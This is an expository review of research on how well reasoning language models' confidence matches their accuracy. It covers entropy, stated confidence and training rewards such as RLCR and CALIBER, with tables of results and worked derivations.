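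The damage seems to be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further tuning on labelled examples restored the calibration of a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered its accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

Lamb and colleagues made a much smaller repair of the same type by choosing a single temperature, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. One of their methods chose the temperature that minimised the loss on reference answers, so changing the temperature again can't lower that loss further. They tested only short answers from instruction-tuned models.

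### Agreement in long scientific answers

All these measurements after reinforcement learning use token probabilities or the accuracy of votes. In the largest recent test of agreement between answers, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from up to 20 models. They report that agreement across ten responses stayed well calibrated in both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even on hard questions that needed long answers. This is a more favourable result than Nakkiran and colleagues found in maths.

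The disagreement comes partly from method. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately, answering "yes" if it was right and "no" if it was wrong, so three of every four correct judgements were "no". Errors cannot be spread across several different answers when only two are possible, which removes one cause of a weak plurality.

The main summary figure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, can also make calibration look better than it is. If answers with confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model would be underconfident throughout. The calibration plots are better evidence because they show how closely confidence matches accuracy, and Müller and colleagues describe them as well aligned across models and tasks. Their result is good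 evidence that reasoning does not always break calibration, but it does not contradict the weak pluralities on problems with many possible answers.

After reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral models almost always assigned the final option letter a probability near 0 or 1, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still spread probability over several options. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in how the developers trained their models explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to test it.

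### Low token entropy and accuracy

Low token entropy after training means that the next token is predictable from the text so far. It guarantees that the answers agree only if the total over the whole response is also low, because the entropy of the answer cannot exceed the expected sum of the token entropies. If a 400-token response averages 0.001 bits per token, the total is 0.4 bits, and the leading answer must have a probability of at least 92%. At 0.05 bits per token, which would still look very low, the total is 20 bits, and the answers could differ widely.

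A large change in the model's answers may barely change the average entropy, because averaging dilutes the effect of any single choice. If training made the model write "2021" every time in the head-of-state example, the average entropy of a 400-token response would fall by only 0.0024 bits per token.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In Fan's example, training on rewards removes all the entropy of the answer and makes single responses more accurate, but the most common answer is still wrong on 30% of the problems.

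## Can reasoning models state how likely they are to be right?

When every sample gives the same answer, agreement between samples cannot show whether that answer is right. Wagner and Abend suggest asking the model to state a probability in its response instead. This method, called "verbalized confidence", needs only one response. According to *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it also works with closed reasoning models, whose interfaces generally hide token probabilities.

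Reasoning also makes the answer's probability less useful, because much of the uncertainty lies earlier in the trace. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the probability of the chosen option letter with stated confidence. In models that answered without reasoning, the letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. In reasoning models this advantage disappeared, and stated confidence did better in four of seven combinations of model and benchmark.

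The answer's probability is sometimes useful, though. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the scores they tried, but a poor ECE of 0.36. On maths problems, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The HotpotQA responses averaged only 92 tokens, so the text before the answer had less room to determine what the answer would be.

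### Evidence that reasoning helps

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built from the same or closely related base models. All had about 32 billion parameters. The models solved each question, assessed their confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, across six sets of 1,000 questions, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and ranking. The table shows two of the pairs on factual questions, where reasoning does little to improve accuracy.

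| | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 72% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 52% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 81% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57% | 0.209 | 0.721 |

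These pairs differ in their training as well as in how they reason. Qwen3 should give a cleaner comparison, because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. But the paper's main tables show identical results for Qwen3 with reasoning and for QwQ, a different model. This is probably a copying error, and it puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues changed how three ordinary models reasoned without changing their weights. They showed the models three examples of a reasoning model's traces, including places where it explored alternatives and reconsidered. All three models then stated their confidence more accurately on both factual datasets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

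They also stopped traces after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration mostly improved steadily along the trace in reasoning models, but not in ordinary models. When GPT-4.1 edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to leave only the steps that supported the final answer, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. This edit removed the evidence against the answer, which might have made any reader of the trace more confident. Removing phrases such as "maybe" raised the ECE to 0.109 but improved the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. Those phrases lowered the stated confidence to more realistic levels but didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

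Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning within one model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They shortened traces by cutting them off and lengthened them by adding "Wait," whenever the model tried to stop. On 270 questions, going from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. On factual questions, accuracy did not improve, but AUROC still did. The model remained overconfident, averaging about 80% confidence in its wrong answers.

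Podolak and Verma then gave the trace to a separate model, GPT-4o mini. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the uncertainty of its predictions had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.85 for the original model's stated confidence. They conclude that the original model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty and has to write out alternatives before it can judge them. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the rank correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.57, which means they often disagreed about particular answers. A model may also have information in its activations that it does not use when it writes a percentage.

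### Evidence that more reasoning hurts

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Mei and colleagues also report that overconfidence grew as reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, especially on questions the models got wrong.

In another test, a model read the finished trace and judged the answer again, in some versions with instructions to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

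*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) also claims that reasoning can induce overconfidence, but its data mostly suggest the opposite. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on 47 trick questions, using prompts that asked for four amounts of reasoning. The average confidence in the table is the sum of the paper's reported accuracy and gap.

| | No reasoning | Two or three sentences | Step by step | Several approaches, with checking |
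|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 73% | 65% | 74% |
| Average stated confidence | 95% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gap | 49 points | 25 points | 34 points | 25 points |

Confidence rose slightly, but accuracy rose much more, so overconfidence halved between the lightest and heaviest settings. The paper bases its claim on ECE, reported as 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a few sentences and 0.015 at the heaviest setting. These values cannot describe the same answers as the table, because ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Errors in different bins can cancel out in that gap but not in ECE. Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence, which could bias all of these figures.

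### Why the studies disagree

Among the stronger studies, Yoon and colleagues mainly compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compare the same reasoning models at different levels of effort. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary model and still become more overconfident when its effort rises from medium to high. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing their reasoning models to continue with "Wait," did not reliably improve calibration.

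The choice of metric also matters, because a model's average confidence in its wrong answers can rise even as its overall confidence gets closer to its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and states 90% confidence in each of those answers. It states 90% for 20 of its wrong answers and 60% for the other 20. With more reasoning, it corrects the 20 doubtful answers and now states 90% for them. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy falls from 24 points to 10, but its average confidence in wrong answers rises from 75% to 90% because only the confident errors remain. A study of confidence in wrong answers has to account for this change in which answers are wrong, or it may mistake the rise for growing overconfidence.

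Prompt wording is a less likely explanation. Yoon and colleagues got the same overall result with several ways of asking for confidence, and Mei and colleagues found that prompting made little difference in reasoning models. The choice of models probably matters more, since rereading the trace helped two of the models Mei and colleagues tested and harmed another.

Question difficulty may also contribute. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the reasoning models in Yoon's study had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.59. Their stated confidence was therefore little help in finding errors on these hard questions, though it was better calibrated than that of ordinary models.

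### Being decided and being right

Kumaran asks whether stated confidence estimates correctness at all. In his experiment, a model answers a question and states its confidence. In a separate step, it sees its answer, along with any reasoning trace, and either commits to it or abstains with "I don't know". The measure is

Decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting commitment − AUROC for predicting correctness

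Kumaran tested four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and gpt-oss-120b, on four benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median gap across all 16 was 0.16. For the probability of the option letter, which was available for seven combinations, the median gap was −0.03.

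A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is the best possible estimate of correctness. For example, if a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds 80%, confidence predicts commitment perfectly, but some answers with 90% confidence will still be wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the letter's probability could predict. In ordinary models, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

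This rules out the simplest version of the threshold explanation, but stated confidence and commitment could still share a mistake. A model that misjudges a hard question as easy will probably state high confidence and commit. The two will then agree with each other more than with whether the answer is correct, even if both come from an attempt to estimate correctness. The test is also weaker for reasoning models, because the letter's probability reflects so little of their uncertainty.

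Activations from Gemma 4 31B support the idea that stated confidence and the decision to abstain have a common source. A linear probe on activations immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. Adding a vector associated with stated confidence to the activations also changed how often the model abstained.

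### Why a right-or-wrong reward ignores doubt

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and q the confidence it states. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Expected reward = p

The reward does not depend on the stated confidence q, so a model is not penalized for stating 100% when its answer has a 60% chance of being right. Guessing also never gets a lower reward than declining to answer, which gets 0.

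Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Reward = c − (q − c)²

The answer is right with probability p, so the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Multiplying out the bracket gives (q − p)² + p − p², which leaves

Expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

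For any given answer, the model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right (q = p). With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. Stating the true chance earns p² on average, which rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would create a similar flaw. A calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, using natural logarithms, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

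The derivation shows which stated number gets the most reward, but not whether the model can work out that number. If a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it does best by stating its average success rate every time, which is a constant score like the one in the first section.

### Calibration rewards in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including trivia, science and maths. The classifier in the table is a second language model they trained to judge the first one's answers.

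| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | New tasks accuracy | New tasks ECE | New tasks AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same model with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

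After training for correctness alone, the model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% almost every time. Its ECE on HotpotQA was still lower than the base model's, because it was right more often. On the new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, but an ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still large. On these tasks, when the model gave different answers to the same question in different samples, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

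The results were less favourable when Damani and colleagues trained on maths. RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary training on maths, at about 73%, but its AUROC was 0.67, against 0.78 for the classifier. Starting with 500 written examples of how to assess uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When prompted to do this, the ordinary HotpotQA model still had an ECE of 0.34 there. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped this analysis, and skipping it cut responses from 249 tokens to 113. Weighting votes by the RLCR model's stated confidence was also more accurate than a plain majority vote, unlike the weighting methods in Althoubi's tests.

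### When a model rarely states low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model writes it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence. They call this starting distribution of confidence values the confidence prior.

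To see why the prior matters, let π(i) be the probability that the model states confidence value i, u(i) the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. Training pushes the logit of value i in proportion to

π(i) × [u(i) − J]

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. Stating 30% gives a much better average Brier reward, −0.21 compared with −0.63. But the training push towards stating 30% is only 0.004, compared with 0.106 if the model stated each value half the time. In practice, the model may not even sample 30%, since it would appear in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

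When Wang and colleagues applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had raised AUROC with the same reward, so a poor prior does not always prevent improvement. They started from a base model, while Qwen3-8B had already been trained to reason, which may explain the difference.

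Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets the target

Target confidence = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + ½ × c

If 20 of 50 responses are right, the target confidence is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one. The method then selects equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model practises stating low and middling confidence. It learns to state confidence from all these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report that this improved calibration and ranking with five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

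These targets are compromises, because a model that could perfectly recognise its errors should state 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one, not 70% or 20%. The later reinforcement learning can correct this, because its reward depends on whether the particular answer is right.

Supervised training can also work without reinforcement learning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to state, for each GSM8K question, the share of ten attempts that had succeeded. The training loss included only the confidence tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on GSM8K and from 0.47 to 0.18 on MATH-500, which was not used in training. Accuracy on MATH-500 also rose from 41% to 57%. Jang and colleagues attribute such gains to longer responses in which the model checked its work.

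### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model starts reasoning, its confidence can reflect only how often it is likely to answer the question correctly. Afterwards, it can also reflect the particular reasoning trace and answer. In the head-of-state example, the model names the right monarch about 60% of the time, so its confidence should be 60% at the start and 0% once it has wrongly answered Queen Elizabeth.

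In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state both confidences. The target for the earlier confidence is the share of sampled responses to the question that are right. The target for the later one is 1 if the response itself is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each confidence has its own Brier-type reward, and the model is also rewarded for correctness and for using the required format. In a warm-up stage, the model trains only on the earlier confidence and the format, because the stronger signals from the other rewards would otherwise overwhelm the signal for the earlier confidence.

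The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of other methods. The table gives results for the larger model. GPQA Diamond was a new task for the models.

| | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 59.9% | 0.400 | 0.503 |
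| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 42.8% | 0.130 | 0.618 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.571 |
| CALIBER, confidence after reasoning | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |

On maths, the model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had almost the same ECE as CALIBER, but its AUROC was close to chance, so it probably gave nearly every question the same confidence. CALIBER lowered maths accuracy by 1.6 points compared with training for correctness alone, and by 0.9 points in the smaller model. RLCR's accuracy on GPQA was 17 points lower than that of ordinary training, so a calibration reward can greatly reduce accuracy on a new task even when accuracy on the training task looks normal.

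CALIBER also had the lowest ECE on TriviaQA with both models. On SimpleQA, where every method was right only about 5% of the time, the larger model's ECE was still 0.40. The maths results probably look slightly better than they should for all the methods, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which version of each model to report.

To test whether the choice of targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, so that the later confidence was trained to match the question's overall success rate and the earlier confidence to match whether a particular answer was right. On maths, the smaller model did about as well either way. On new tasks, ECE was higher with the swapped targets in all six comparisons, rising from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA. A likely reason is that the swapped reward discourages the model from using information in the particular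 answer when it states its later confidence. The swap should matter less for the earlier confidence, because the average of many right-or-wrong labels is the success rate.

With the correct targets, confidence changed in the right direction during reasoning, but not by much. On new tasks, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and fell by 4 when it was wrong.

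### Marking doubt during reasoning

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) train one model to state its confidence in its final answer and another to write an "uncertain" marker while it reasons. The final confidence comes too late to prevent a mistake, but a system could respond to the marker by searching for documents before the model answers.

The reward for the final confidence q is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is algebraically the same as RLCR's reward. In tests on factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

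The rewards for the marker model are as follows, with an additional penalty for using the marker more than twice.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

An answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5p with it. If writing the marker does not change the answer, including it earns more only when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker therefore indicates whether p is above or below a threshold that the researchers chose.

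On six sets of factual questions, training raised the share of wrong answers with a marker from 38% to 59%, and accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%. But the share of responses that included the required answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If responses without this line were counted as wrong, accuracy among responses that included it was about 30% before training and 29% after. The gain in accuracy may therefore come entirely from learning the format.

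The marker appeared at many different points in the responses, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the model flags risky steps as it reasons. However, the reward depends only on whether the marker appears and whether the final answer is right, so the model gets no extra reward for putting the marker at the step where the reasoning could go wrong. Resampling from the text around each marker would show whether the outcome distribution changes sharply there.

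### What a guessing rate leaves out

Some tests let a model decline to answer and report how often it guesses instead:

Guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

The table compares two hypothetical models on 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Refusals | 20 | 60 |
| Guessing rate | 50% | 25% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 75% | 50% |

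Model B has half the guessing rate, but the answers it gives are less likely to be correct. The guessing rate does not count correct answers. It also does not measure calibration, since it involves no stated probabilities, or show how many of the refused questions the model would have answered correctly.

A model's guessing rate also depends on how heavily it weighs mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 75% when k is 3. Two models with the same knowledge and equally good estimates of their chance of being right could therefore have very different guessing rates. In Kumaran's experiment, removing a cautionary sentence from the prompt made ordinary models abstain less often.

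In Kumaran's test, reasoning models abstained on 4% to 46% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. They always abstained more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right, but the difference was only 5 to 26 percentage points. To measure whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong, a test needs to record the answer the model would have given, as this one does.
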